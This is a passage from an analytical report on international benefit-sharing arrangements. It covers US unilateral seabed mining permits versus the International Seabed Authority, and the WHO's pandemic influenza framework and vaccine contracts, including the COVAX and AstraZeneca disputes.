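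The clause is the closest thing in the Agreement to a remedy for delay. It lets a mining company's sponsoring state set a date after which the Council must act even if the rules are unfinished, but developing states waiting for technology or for a formula to divide royalties have no equivalent. A provisional approval could even let a mine open before the Authority had fixed the royalty.

### The American route

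In March 2025, while the Council was meeting, TMC announced that it would seek permission from the United States instead. The following month, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for seabed mining in American and international waters. TMC's new American subsidiary, TMC USA, soon applied to NOAA for two exploration licences and a commercial recovery permit.

NOAA changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company can apply for a licence and a recovery permit together, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). TMC USA filed a combined application the next day. It enlarged the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Parts of the larger area overlap with areas that its sister companies, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, hold from the Authority.

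Other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría found evidence that at least seven had submitted about a dozen applications since April 2025, nine of which seemed to be active. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the areas they had requested or already held under American law together covered about half as much seabed as the Authority had allocated. Some of the claims cover sites that the Authority has reserved for developing countries.

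By November 2026 NOAA had not issued a permit to mine. It had certified one of TMC USA's exploration applications, meaning it found the company capable and its plans adequate. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, claiming that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). TMC expected a decision on the combined application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*, a French version of the same Reuters story, specifies that this decision would also be a certification. The company expected the whole process to end by early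 2027. A NOAA official was more cautious, promising a first mining permit within twelve months, according to van Dyke's industry newsletter *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

The US government still maintains, as it did in its 1980 act, that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, and accepts only a duty of reasonable regard for other states. The Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities reject this. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, said in 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

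The disagreement is over whether the common heritage principle has become customary law, which binds even states that never signed the treaty. The treaty's near-universal membership is good evidence that it has. A state can be exempt from a custom if it objected persistently while the custom was forming. The United States objected to the convention's mining rules, but it had voted for the 1970 declaration on the common heritage. It can therefore more plausibly claim to be exempt from the Authority's fees and procedures than from the principle that nobody may appropriate the seabed.

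No international court is likely to rule against the United States on this point, because the United States has not accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice or the Law of the Sea tribunal. The Authority's members could ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion on activities outside the convention. IISD's *complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* reports that they discussed doing so in July 2026. Other governments and investors would take the opinion seriously, but it would not bind the United States.

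### The Authority's leverage over TMC

The Authority has contracts with TMC's two subsidiaries, NORI and TOML. In July 2025 its Council asked for more information from contractors that might be breaking their obligations, and its Legal and Technical Commission later identified two contractors that needed "specific attention". Koch says the inquiry was largely a response to TMC's turn to the American system. NORI called the Council's decision unlawful and sued in June 2026, and TOML brought a similar case.

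Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, points out that these were the first contentious cases to reach the Seabed Disputes Chamber under the seabed rules. The Chamber ruled on urgent measures on 18 July, about six weeks after NORI filed. NORI had asked it to suspend the inquiry, according to ITLOS's press release *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). The judges unanimously let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions so that NORI could answer them. They did not decide whether NORI had broken its contract. The International Seabed Authority replied in its *statement on the orders delivered by the seabed disputes chamber* that it would continue to carry out its mandate.

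The dispute system that remained after the 1994 changes is therefore quick and binding, at least on the Authority. The first party to use it was a contractor, to slow down an investigation, and no developing country has yet used it to claim a benefit.

NORI's fifteen-year contract was due to expire that same month, which gave the Authority an unusual chance to apply pressure. The Pacific Islands News Association's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority extended the contract. The Agreement left little room to refuse, since under it the Authority "shall" approve an extension of up to five years if the contractor tried in good faith to comply but could not prepare for mining for reasons beyond its control. The missing Mining Code is an obvious reason of that kind. The Authority had also assured the judges that it would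 keep the extension separate from the inquiry. It can still penalise NORI if the inquiry finds a serious breach, but for now TMC keeps its rights under one system while applying for a permit under the other.

Progress on the Mining Code might have made leaving less attractive. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* reports that in March 2026 Carvalho said she wanted the rules finished by the end of the year, partly because of American policy. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, which wants a moratorium, answered that a code would not bring companies back and that more than 30 disagreements remained. The July session ended without a code. It also postponed a review of how well the Authority serves humanity as a whole, according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Contractors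 have spent much less on exploration than they planned and blame the lack of rules.

A pause would be defensible on environmental grounds, since scientists know little about the ecosystems that mining would disturb, but it would also postpone every payment in the sharing system. Both supporters of early mining and people who oppose any mining can prevent the Enterprise from receiving anything.

### What unilateral mining would do to the sharing duty

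A company mining under an American permit would owe the Authority nothing. For the earlier example of a mine selling $500 million of metal a year, the 1982 royalty would have started at $25 million a year. The new rate is still unknown, but the Authority would lose $5 million a year for each percentage point. The American law of 1980 originally provided for some sharing. It taxed seabed minerals and put the proceeds in a trust fund that could help pay what a future treaty required, but Congress limited the tax to ten years.

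Mining on reserved sites would do more lasting damage. The Authority could in principle recover unpaid money, but nodules take millions of years to form, so a site that an American permit holder had stripped would be useless to the Enterprise or a developing state. The rival system would also weaken the Authority's position in royalty negotiations. A company that can choose between two licences will compare their costs, and members that want to keep their contractors will have a reason to argue for lower rates.

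The strongest sanction available is Article 137 of the convention, which forbids parties to recognise rights over minerals taken from the international seabed outside the convention's rules. If parties applied this strictly, a smelter in Japan or a car maker in Germany could not safely buy the metal. In the formula C < pL + D, L would then be large for any company that depends on foreign processing or customers.

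The probability p is much harder to judge. Governments would have to trace the metal, pass laws against buying it and accept a dispute with the United States while they want secure supplies of nickel and cobalt. Koch reports that Japan, a party to the convention, strengthened its cooperation with Washington on critical minerals in early 2026. If members decline to enforce Article 137, a company could mine a site reserved for developing countries and sell the metal in states that had promised not to recognise its claim.

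## The 2011 influenza framework and its contracts with manufacturers

Developing countries had more bargaining power in the dispute over influenza viruses than they had over the seabed, because they held virus samples that vaccine makers needed. Since 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a network of laboratories that collects influenza viruses from around the world, and companies use these viruses to develop vaccines. In late 2006 and early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending the network samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed dozens of Indonesians. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it feared that in a pandemic it would be unable to afford such a vaccine or even obtain one. According to *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* (Zhang, Matsui and colleagues, 2010), Indonesia demanded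 a legally binding agreement on benefits, and attention to patents, before it would share samples again.

Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity (1992), which gives governments control over access to genetic resources in their territory. Rich states replied that the convention did not apply to influenza viruses. They had a point, since viruses cross borders by themselves and no country cultivates or conserves them. Rhodes (2015), in *Potential International Approaches to Ownership/Control of Human Genetic Resources*, thinks states later extended sovereign rights to viruses on "quite spurious grounds". But Indonesia didn't have to win the legal argument, because it had the samples and no treaty clearly obliged it to hand them over. Geng and Yu (2026), in *Navigating the policy landscape*, note that lawyers still disagree about whether the International Health Regulations'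 duty to report outbreaks covers information about the pathogens themselves.

The refusal put immediate pressure on other countries. Influenza viruses mutate, so manufacturers need fresh samples, and governments need them to detect an approaching pandemic. Indonesia could also resume sharing as soon as it received an acceptable offer, whereas a disappointed member of the NPT could retaliate only by refusing inspections or threatening to build weapons. Indonesia's leverage was limited, however, because another country with the same strain could supply it instead, and withholding samples put Indonesians at risk too.

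### The plant treaty's contract

Negotiators already had a model for attaching benefit-sharing obligations to biological samples. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources, which entered into force in 2004, lets plant breeders obtain seeds of important food and forage crops from a shared pool. In return, they sign a standard material transfer agreement, which the treaty's members adopted in 2006.

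A breeder owes money if it sells a new variety that incorporates material from the pool and stops others from using that variety for research and breeding, for example by patenting it. The rate is 1.1 per cent of sales less a 30 per cent deduction, or 0.77 per cent. On sales of $10 million, the breeder would pay $77,000 into a fund that supports farmers in developing countries. It could instead pay 0.5 per cent on everything it sells of that crop for ten years, whether or not it used the pool's material. If the breeder leaves the variety available for further breeding, payment is voluntary.

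The contract also names the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization as third-party beneficiary to enforce it, because the seed supplier and the breeder who sign it may have little interest in collecting money for farmers elsewhere. Although the organization is not a signatory, it can demand information, start a dispute over a missing payment and take it to binding arbitration.

The treaty is legally well designed but has raised very little money. Its fund received its first payment from a user of the pool only in 2018, when the Dutch seed company Nunhems paid about $119,000. Governments have donated nearly all the rest. Income has been low partly because new varieties take years to develop, but mainly because breeders can avoid the event that makes payment due. They can take seeds from their own collections, or protect a variety with plant breeders' rights, which usually don't trigger payment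 because they let competitors breed from the variety.

### From a refusal to a resolution

WHO members began negotiating a framework for influenza in 2007. According to Zhang and colleagues, the United States and the European Union opposed any contract that made benefits legally binding or restricted patents, arguing that strong patents motivate companies to develop vaccines, which eventually help poor countries too. Developing countries wanted binding benefits and no patents on products made with shared samples. Their case became stronger in 2009, when an H1N1 influenza pandemic began and rich countries that had ordered in advance received most of the early vaccine.

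Zhang and colleagues also surveyed researchers, ethics committee members and policymakers in five countries between 2005 and 2008. They asked whether contracts should guarantee the source population access to products, such as drugs, developed from research on its samples. Agreement ranged from 47 per cent in Japan to 89 per cent in Egypt. The survey is weak evidence about influenza, because the questions concerned human tissue in general and the researchers used convenience samples outside Japan. Still, it suggests that even in a rich country many of the people involved did not object to such terms.

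In May 2011 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (PIP Framework). Developing countries got binding benefits from companies and other users outside the WHO's laboratories, but did not get a ban on patents included in the standard contract for those users.

### How a resolution leads to a contract

The Framework is not a treaty. Its second edition, the WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022), provides that members "should urge" vaccine manufacturers to set aside part of their production for developing countries. A government that does not do this breaks no rule that a court could apply. The Framework binds companies by requiring them to sign a contract before they receive the virus.

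1. A national laboratory sends a virus sample to another laboratory in the WHO's network. A contract known as SMTA1 governs transfers inside the network and contains no duty to share vaccines or money.
2. Laboratories in the network analyse the virus and prepare versions that manufacturers can use to make vaccine.
3. A company, university or other outsider obtains the material. A public database records the transfer, and a notice in the shipment informs the recipient that it must sign a second contract, SMTA2, with the WHO.
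4. The recipient chooses its commitments from a menu, negotiates the remaining terms and signs.

SMTA2 is binding because the company consents to it, whatever the legal status of the resolution. Walckiers, Frison and Aubry (2024), in *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response*, report that commentators have praised this use of a non-binding framework to create binding contracts. The contracts also avoid the problem that delayed the seabed convention, because a manufacturer can sign one without its home government's approval.

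The third step is weak because the notice travels with the virus, so a recipient may have the material before it has signed a contract. If it then refuses to sign, the WHO can deny it further samples but would find it hard to sue for vaccine, because the standard contract leaves so many terms open that an arbitrator could hardly work out what the unsigned agreement would have required.

### The menu for manufacturers

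The standard text of SMTA2 that the WHO put to the Assembly in 2011 requires a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to accept at least two of six options:

- donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO in "real time", meaning as the factory produces it;
- reserve at least 10 per cent, also in real time, for the WHO to buy at affordable prices;
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral treatment;
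- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices;
- license its technology and know-how to manufacturers in developing countries on fair and reasonable terms;
- grant licences without royalties to those manufacturers, or to the WHO, which could then license them.

A footnote to each of the first two options allows "a range of 5-20%" because the WHO needs flexibility in negotiations. The WHO sets the delivery timetable in consultation with the Framework's advisory group and in coordination with the company. This is an advantage over most benefit-sharing promises, in which the party that owes the benefit can delay the event that makes it due.

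The fifth option resembles the technology transfer duty in the 1982 seabed convention and uses the same words, "fair and reasonable", but a manufacturer can avoid it by choosing two others. Knowledge Ecology International's *Article 10. WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System* (2023), a commentary by an access-to-medicines advocacy group, found that no vaccine maker had agreed to license its technology. All 14 vaccine contracts then in force combined donated doses with reserved ones.

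| Manufacturers | Donated | Reserved at affordable prices |
|---|---|---|
| Nine, including GSK, Sinovac, Takeda and the Serum Institute of India | 8% | 2% |
| Medimmune (United States) | 9% | 1% |
| Green Cross (South Korea) | 7% | 3% |
| Government Pharmaceutical Organization (Thailand) | 5% | 5% |
| Seqirus (Britain) | 10% | 2.5% |
| Sanofi Pasteur (France) | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The standard text suggests a total of 20 per cent, but 12 of the 14 companies promised 10. The footnote appears to set a minimum of 5 per cent for each option, but only Sanofi's and the Thai producer's contracts reserve at least that much. The WHO may have treated donated and reserved doses as interchangeable. If so, poor countries often benefited, since a donated dose is worth more to them than one they or the WHO must pay for.

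The WHO could not have demanded much more without losing signatories. Companies can sometimes get a virus directly from the country where it appeared, which the Framework allows as long as the WHO's network has priority. They can also do part of their work from published genetic sequences, which SMTA2 does not cover. Knowledge Ecology International expects companies to take part less as the obligations grow. It would rather separate benefits from access to viruses and charge a levy on profitable vaccines, drugs and tests, to reward people who openly share samples, data or know-how. At its illustrative rate of 2 per cent, the levy on a product with sales of $1 billion would raise $20 million. Governments would have to agree to the levy, whereas the WHO can sign a contract with one willing company.

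### Other recipients

Manufacturers of other relevant products, such as diagnostic tests, need to make only one commitment. They can donate or reserve test kits, strengthen laboratories in developing countries, support technology transfer or grant one of the two kinds of licence. Two of these companies have signed. Quidel agreed in 2016 to reserve at least 250,000 kits at affordable prices, and Becton Dickinson agreed in 2018 to donate 25 million syringes.

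Universities, research institutes and biotechnology companies that do not manufacture such products need only "consider contributing", which gives the WHO almost nothing to enforce. The WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists 93 agreements, 76 of them with recipients of this kind. Twenty-nine of those 76 offered to contribute something, usually training. The University of Siena, for example, hosted a workshop on laboratory quality and safety for 13 people from 12 countries.

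### Breach, disputes and governing law

The standard text has no clause on the consequences of breach and sets no penalty for late delivery, whereas the 1982 seabed rules specified fines and the loss of a mine. The standard text also requires no deposit, so D is zero in the formula C < pL + D. A manufacturer that already has the virus has less to fear from losing access to the next one, so L depends mostly on damages and reputation.

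If negotiation fails, disputes go to binding arbitration "on conditions that are mutually agreed by the parties". A company could therefore delay a case by disagreeing about those conditions, unless the signed contract settles how to choose the arbitrators and which procedure they follow. The text also leaves governing law, liability, termination and force majeure to negotiation. The force majeure clause would matter if a government banned vaccine exports.

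The governing law could determine how much a company owes for breaking its promise. Suppose a company fails to deliver a million doses it agreed to donate. The WHO would claim the cost of replacing them, but the company might reply that the WHO had lost nothing, because it had paid nothing for the doses and would have given them away. Legal systems differ in how far a party can recover for losses suffered by others. A contract that fixed a sum for each undelivered dose would avoid this dispute.

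The text preserves the WHO's immunity from national courts, so a company with a complaint has to rely on arbitration. Contracts with manufacturers come up for review at least every four years, because products and companies change. GSK's earlier contract promised 7.5 per cent free and 2.5 per cent at affordable prices. The contract it signed in May 2022 changed those shares to 8 per cent and 2 per cent.

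### The 2019 amendment on indirect use

The original contract applied to whoever received the virus. A vaccine maker could therefore hire a university laboratory that already had the virus to test a vaccine, without receiving the virus itself. The university would only have had to consider contributing, and the manufacturer would have owed nothing. The WHO would not say whether any company had done this, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development*.

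In May 2019, after five consultations led by Australia and South Africa, the Assembly amended a footnote to SMTA2. A manufacturer must now sign its own SMTA2 if it has a contract or formal agreement with a recipient or a network laboratory to use the virus on the manufacturer's behalf. The rule applies only if the agreement is meant to commercialise the manufacturer's vaccine, diagnostic or drug, put it to public use or get regulatory approval for it. A company that only reads a laboratory's published results does not have to sign.

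The Assembly cannot impose a contract on a company by amending a footnote. If a manufacturer ignores the rule, the WHO's best option is probably to pressure the laboratory that did the work, which does depend on the network for samples. The amendment should work well for companies that commission research openly and value their relations with the WHO.

### The annual payment by manufacturers

The Framework's other source of benefits is the Partnership Contribution, which makers of influenza vaccines, diagnostics and drugs pay every year if they use the WHO's network. These payments are supposed to cover half of the network's running costs, which the WHO estimated at about $56.5 million for 2010, so the companies' share is roughly $28 million a year.

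Each company's share of the annual payment depends on its average sales of influenza products over three recent years and the last pandemic year. In one early allocation, the three largest contributors, GSK, Roche and Sanofi, were allocated about $6.2 million each, and more than a dozen small companies were allocated $2,799 each. Roche was included although it had not signed an SMTA2, so a company can owe the annual payment without having promised any products.

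Wageningen University & Research's *PIP Framework* says that outside recipients must make the payment in exchange for biological material, but also calls it a "donation". The obligation is indeed ambiguous. Companies are expected to pay, but the Framework is only a resolution, and the standard SMTA2 has no clause on the Partnership Contribution. Unless a company has agreed to pay in another document, the WHO could not take it to arbitration for refusing. The WHO could threaten to withhold viruses, but the threat is hard to believe because withholding them might reduce the world's supply of vaccine.

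Even so, companies have mostly paid. The WHO has collected $350 million, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*, or roughly nine-tenths of the $392 million it sought from 2012 to 2025 at $28 million a year. The low cost probably explains much of this. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (Marsden and Mazur, 2025) puts world demand for seasonal influenza vaccine at about 760 million doses in 2022. At that volume, $28 million is less than 4 cents per dose, even if makers of drugs and diagnostics paid nothing.

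### Money received and vaccine promised

The WHO also reports that it has signed more than 100 SMTA2s, supported 86 countries and secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production.

| Benefit | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership Contribution | About $350 million | Received |
| Pandemic vaccine | About 11% of future production | Promised, partly free and partly for purchase |
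| Antiviral drugs | Up to 5 million treatment courses | Promised |
| Diagnostic kits | 250,000 | Promised |
| Syringes | 25 million | Promised free of charge |

The money pays for preparedness, pandemic response and the Framework's secretariat. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, lists laboratories, disease surveillance and drug regulation among the areas that have benefited, but calls the funds limited and a supplement to other sources. Even if all $350 million had gone directly to the 86 countries, they would have received an average of only about $290,000 each per year. The head of Egypt's drug regulator credits the support with helping his agency become the first in Africa to reach the WHO's third level of regulatory maturity for both vaccines and medicines. The WHO published his remarks among tributes from its partners, so they are hardly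 independent evidence, but the money has clearly paid for work that was carried out.

Companies have promised the WHO a share of whatever vaccine they produce in the next influenza pandemic. That vaccine does not exist yet, so the WHO has no stockpile to fall back on if they fail to deliver.

Suppose a manufacturer has promised to donate 8 per cent of its vaccine to the WHO and reserve another 2 per cent for the WHO to buy at an affordable price. If it produces 5 million doses a week, it must donate 400,000 and offer 100,000 for sale each week. At a hypothetical price of $3 a dose, the WHO would need $300,000 a week to buy the reserved doses. After 20 weeks, the manufacturer would have made 100 million doses, and the WHO would have been entitled to 10 million of them. That is enough for 5 million people if everyone needs two doses, as Marsden and Mazur expect for most H5N1 vaccines.

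Without real-time delivery, the company in this example could serve its other customers first. Producing their 90 million doses would take 18 weeks, so the WHO would receive nothing until week 19. But a percentage share exposes the WHO to production problems. If contamination cut output to 1 million doses one week, the WHO's share for that week would fall to 100,000. A company that decided not to make pandemic vaccine would owe no doses.

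The total number of doses promised is also uncertain. Marsden and Mazur cite WHO estimates that the world could make 4.13 billion doses of pandemic vaccine in a moderate scenario and 8.26 billion in the best case. Eleven per cent of that would be about 450 million to 910 million doses. But most signatories promised only 10 per cent of their own production, so their promises could equal 11 per cent of world production only if they made nearly all the world's vaccine or the largest of them promised well over 10 per cent. The 11 per cent may instead refer to the signatories' output alone. According to the WHO, the contracts secured about four times the pandemic vaccine available in 2009. If this refers to the 78 million doses that the WHO distributed in that pandemic, the total is lower, at about 310 million.

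### Who can sue

If a manufacturer breaks its contract, the WHO can seek an arbitral award and ask courts in most countries to enforce it. This is a stronger remedy than Article IV of the NPT offers. The states on whose behalf the WHO would claim are in a much weaker position than the WHO.

Legal scholar Michelle Rourke and her co-authors, cited by Walckiers and colleagues, point out that SMTA2 creates no direct obligations between the states that supply a virus and the outside users, such as manufacturers, that receive it. If Indonesia provided the strain for a successful vaccine, it could not demand any doses from the manufacturer. It would have to wait for the WHO to distribute its own share of doses according to public health risk and need, and another country might have a stronger claim.

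A country hoping to receive vaccine is not a party to the contract either. Some legal systems let third parties enforce a contract made for their benefit. English law does so if the contract identifies them at least as members of a class, unless the parties have ruled it out. But the company promises to deliver to the WHO, which decides later who needs the vaccine most, and until then no country could easily show that particular doses were meant for it. The governing law also depends on what each company negotiated, so a state might have a claim under one contract and none under another.

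Giving the claim to one organisation has advantages. The WHO can negotiate with a multinational company on behalf of countries that would get little attention individually, and it can coordinate deliveries. Having a single claimant also prevents many governments from suing over the same shipment, which would help none of them. The plant treaty similarly put the Food and Agriculture Organization in charge of enforcement.

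The contracts depend on the WHO's willingness to enforce them. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* doubts that the WHO has proved as strong a bargainer as the Framework's negotiators expected. In a pandemic, the WHO would need further supplies from the company it was thinking of suing, and that company's home government might be an important WHO donor. Member states could use the World Health Assembly to press the WHO to bring a case, but the WHO's immunity would prevent a national court from ordering it to do so.

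Geng and Yu point out that the Framework does not impose a treaty duty to share viruses, so a poorer country that distrusts the bargain can still stop sending samples, as Indonesia did. Withholding samples affects the whole network, including companies that have kept their promises. It is also least useful when vaccine deliveries fall due, because by then the virus has spread to many countries and manufacturers have what they need. Rourke (2019), in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*, concludes that in a pandemic the Framework will protect access to samples but may be less effective in delivering vaccines and drugs to the countries that need them.

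## Vaccine contracts under pressure and the pandemic treaty talks, 2020 to 2026

The last influenza pandemic began in 2009, two years before the WHO adopted the PIP Framework, so no manufacturer has yet had to deliver pandemic vaccine under an SMTA2. COVID-19 provides the nearest evidence of how contracts for scarce vaccine work. The comparison is imperfect because most of the contracts of 2020 and 2021 were ordinary purchases, and no company owed anyone doses in return for virus samples. But the companies had promised more doses than they could make while governments were demanding to be served first, and SMTA2 signatories would probably face the same problem.

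### COVAX

COVAX was a scheme for buying COVID-19 vaccines jointly. The WHO set it up in 2020 with CEPI, which funds vaccine development, and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, and donors would pay for the doses that went to 92 lower-income economies. In September 2021 the partners said they had raised more than $10 billion and held legally binding commitments for up to 4.5 billion doses, but they had delivered only about 240 million. Deliveries then sped up, partly because rich states donated doses they had ordered for themselves, and reached roughly 900 million by the end of the year, less than half the target.

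One reason was that COVAX's money came late. Britain and the United States had ordered vaccine from AstraZeneca by May 2020, when COVAX had barely begun to collect funds. Donors had pledged about $2.4 billion for the lower-income economies by the end of 2020, and the total did not reach $9.6 billion until a summit in June 2021.

By then other buyers had taken most of the early supply. *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access* (So and Woo, 2020) counted 7.48 billion doses that governments and other buyers had reserved from 13 manufacturers by mid-November 2020. High-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had reserved 51 per cent of them. COVAX's contracts were valid, but a contract for doses at some point in 2021 was of little use to a health ministry that needed them in March.

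COVAX also depended heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. COVAX expected 40 million doses from it in March 2021 and up to 50 million in April. Infections in India then rose sharply, and the government held back nearly all exports, although it never announced a formal ban. The Serum Institute had supplied COVAX with about 28 million doses by that point. UNICEF, which handled deliveries, expected the shortfall to reach 190 million doses by the end of June. Exports to COVAX did not resume until November.

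This was a clear state override, and the Serum Institute could have pleaded it as an excuse if COVAX had sued. It is hard to condemn a government for keeping vaccine at home while its hospitals were running out of oxygen. But a benefit-sharing contract has to work at such times, because demand is likely to be high everywhere else too.

Other governments interfered with supply in less drastic ways. From the end of January 2021 the European Union required companies to get permission before exporting COVID-19 vaccines, and in March Italy used the rule to stop 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The EU exempted shipments to COVAX's lower-income members. The United States gave its own vaccine orders first claim on materials such as filters and bags for growing cells, and the Serum Institute complained that this slowed its production.

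It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. The 190 million doses missing by June were about a sixth of the eventual gap of 1.1 billion, although the Indian stoppage lasted another five months. The COVAX partners blamed export restrictions, bilateral deals, production problems and slow regulatory approval. Even with India's doses, COVAX would probably have missed its target by a wide margin.

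One of COVAX's contracts did lead to arbitration. Gavi had paid the American company Novavax about $700 million in advance for a vaccine that regulators approved too late to be of much use. Each side blamed the other when the deal collapsed, and Gavi began arbitration in January 2023. In a February 2024 settlement, Novavax agreed to pay up to $475 million in instalments until 2028, which recovered a good part of Gavi's money but did not get anyone vaccinated.

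### The European Commission against AstraZeneca

The European Commission was more successful in a Brussels court. In August 2020 it had agreed to buy 300 million doses from AstraZeneca on behalf of EU member states. The company expected to deliver them all by the end of June 2021, including 120 million in the first quarter, but it delivered only about 30 million that quarter. It blamed low yields at a Belgian plant, while factories in Britain continued to supply British patients.

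The contract required AstraZeneca to use its "best reasonable efforts" to supply the doses, but did not guarantee them. It defined these efforts as those that a company of similar size and resources would make, given the urgent need for a vaccine. AstraZeneca's chief executive argued that the company had therefore never committed to a quantity. In the terms used earlier, he was claiming that it had an obligation of conduct and had met it.

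The Commission sued AstraZeneca in April 2021 and asked the court to urgently order delivery of 120 million doses by the end of June and all 300 million by the end of September. On 18 June, eight weeks after the suit began, the court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses in three instalments by 27 September and to pay €10 for every dose it failed to deliver. That penalty was more than five times the price of a dose, which a Belgian minister had accidentally published as €1.78.

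The judge found that AstraZeneca had seriously breached its duty by not using the British factories. This was easy to establish because the contract listed those factories among the sites that could supply the EU. Without that list, the Commission would have had to prove what a hypothetical company of similar size would have done. A duty of effort is evidently much easier to enforce if the contract names the steps required.

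Both sides claimed victory. AstraZeneca pointed out that the order covered far fewer doses than the Commission had requested, and that its deliveries since April already accounted for most of them. It also stressed the court's finding that the Commission had no right to priority over other customers. The parties settled in September 2021. AstraZeneca promised 135 million more doses by the end of the year and the last 65 million by the end of March 2022, with price rebates if it was late. The EU would get its 300 million doses nine months late, by which time it preferred other vaccines.

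Under an SMTA2, the WHO would find it hard to do as well as the Commission, which had a court that could act urgently, a contract that named the factories and enough political weight to make a settlement attractive. The WHO would first have to agree on the conditions of arbitration, and its standard text contains no penalty for each missing dose.

### Whose contract comes first

In the next influenza pandemic, the WHO will compete with governments that have reserved vaccine from the same companies. In 2022 the European Commission signed a contract with GSK that lets participating countries order up to 85 million doses of pandemic influenza vaccine. GSK has also promised a tenth of its pandemic production to the WHO. If GSK could make 5 million doses a week, an illustrative figure, a full European order would take up its whole output for 17 weeks. GSK would also owe the WHO 8.5 million doses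 from that output, so it couldn't deliver both in full in that time.

Under contracts signed in 2023, the EU also pays several vaccine makers, including Pfizer, to keep production lines ready for an emergency. These lines could make up to 325 million doses a year. The EU set aside as much as €160 million a year for this, or about €0.50 per dose of annual capacity. If one of these companies has also promised the WHO a percentage of all the pandemic vaccine it makes, the EU and the WHO both have a claim on doses from the reserved lines.

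Contract law doesn't generally rank one valid contract above another because its purpose is more deserving. Unless the contracts themselves set priorities, a company that cannot supply everyone chooses which customers to let down. It has an incentive to choose those whose claims would cost it least, which would put an SMTA2 at a disadvantage. The government of the country where the factory is can also override the company's choice by blocking exports. In 2009 the Australian manufacturer CSL had a large order for pandemic influenza vaccine from the United States, but Australia required it to meet domestic needs first.

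The host country will therefore probably get doses first, followed by paying customers with strong contracts and then the WHO. A company could avoid the conflict by promising its other customers doses only from the 90 per cent of output that it does not owe to the WHO. Such a clause is easy to write because SMTA2 sets the WHO's share as a percentage, which the seller can exclude before it knows how much vaccine it will make. The WHO could ask for this clause as a condition of signing, though buyers such as the EU would have to accept slightly later delivery.

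### Working from a sequence

The WHO's contracts also depend on companies needing its virus samples, and that need is shrinking. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in early January 2020. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later and injected the first volunteer on 16 March. It designed the vaccine from the published sequence, which anyone could download, rather than from a virus sample.

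An influenza vaccine maker could likewise download the sequence of a new strain, order synthetic copies of the relevant genes and build its vaccine from them. Since SMTA2 does not cover sequences, the company would owe the WHO nothing unless it had already signed a contract. In 2013, before a sample of H7N9 bird flu reached the United States, scientists working with Novartis began making a vaccine virus against it from sequences that Chinese researchers had posted online.

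The gap has only partly opened so far, because most influenza vaccine makers grow viruses in eggs or cells and find it convenient to receive a suitable strain from the network. But the companies that depend least on samples can respond fastest, so they may have the most vaccine to share early in a pandemic.

Negotiators could close the gap by making users sign contracts before they download data. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), some countries want a database open only to those who register and sign contracts with the WHO. (Despite the headline, no state has yet been able to sign the treaty.) David Reddy, head of the pharmaceutical industry's international federation, told KBIA that open publication in 2020 had "worked incredibly well". He was speaking for companies that would have to sign, but the first vaccines were developed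 quickly, which supports his claim.

Companies could also obtain sequences without using a closed database. A user could email them a sequence, or a second country with the same outbreak could sequence the virus itself and publish the result freely. The WHO would then have to prove which source a company had used. Registration might still work for firms that want to stay on good terms with the WHO, but those firms are the least likely to evade a contract anyway.

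### The case against trading samples for vaccine

Some lawyers think the whole exchange is a mistake. Hampton, Eccleston-Turner, Rourke and Switzer (2023), in *"Equity" in the Pandemic Treaty*, call access and benefit-sharing a "false hope". They object mainly that it turns vaccine into payment for a sample, when countries should receive vaccine because their people need it. They also argue that it rewards governments for treating viruses as property to bargain with, and that it leaves the balance of power between rich and poor states largely unchanged.

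Knowledge Ecology International reaches a similar conclusion for more practical reasons. Its briefing for the treaty talks, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), argues that withholding samples gives little leverage because several countries usually have the same pathogen and sharing with one user does not exclude others. Love would have the duty take effect when a government authorises or buys a pandemic product, whatever virus or sequence the company used. Regulators know which vaccines they have approved, so nobody would have to trace a sequence.

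This would give the claimant much more leverage over companies, but only if governments in the most valuable markets, the United States, Europe and Japan, passed the laws and applied them for other countries' benefit. Those governments would also hesitate to refuse their own citizens a vaccine in a pandemic, even if its maker had not given the WHO what it owed. A condition written into purchase contracts beforehand would be more credible than a threat to withhold approval.

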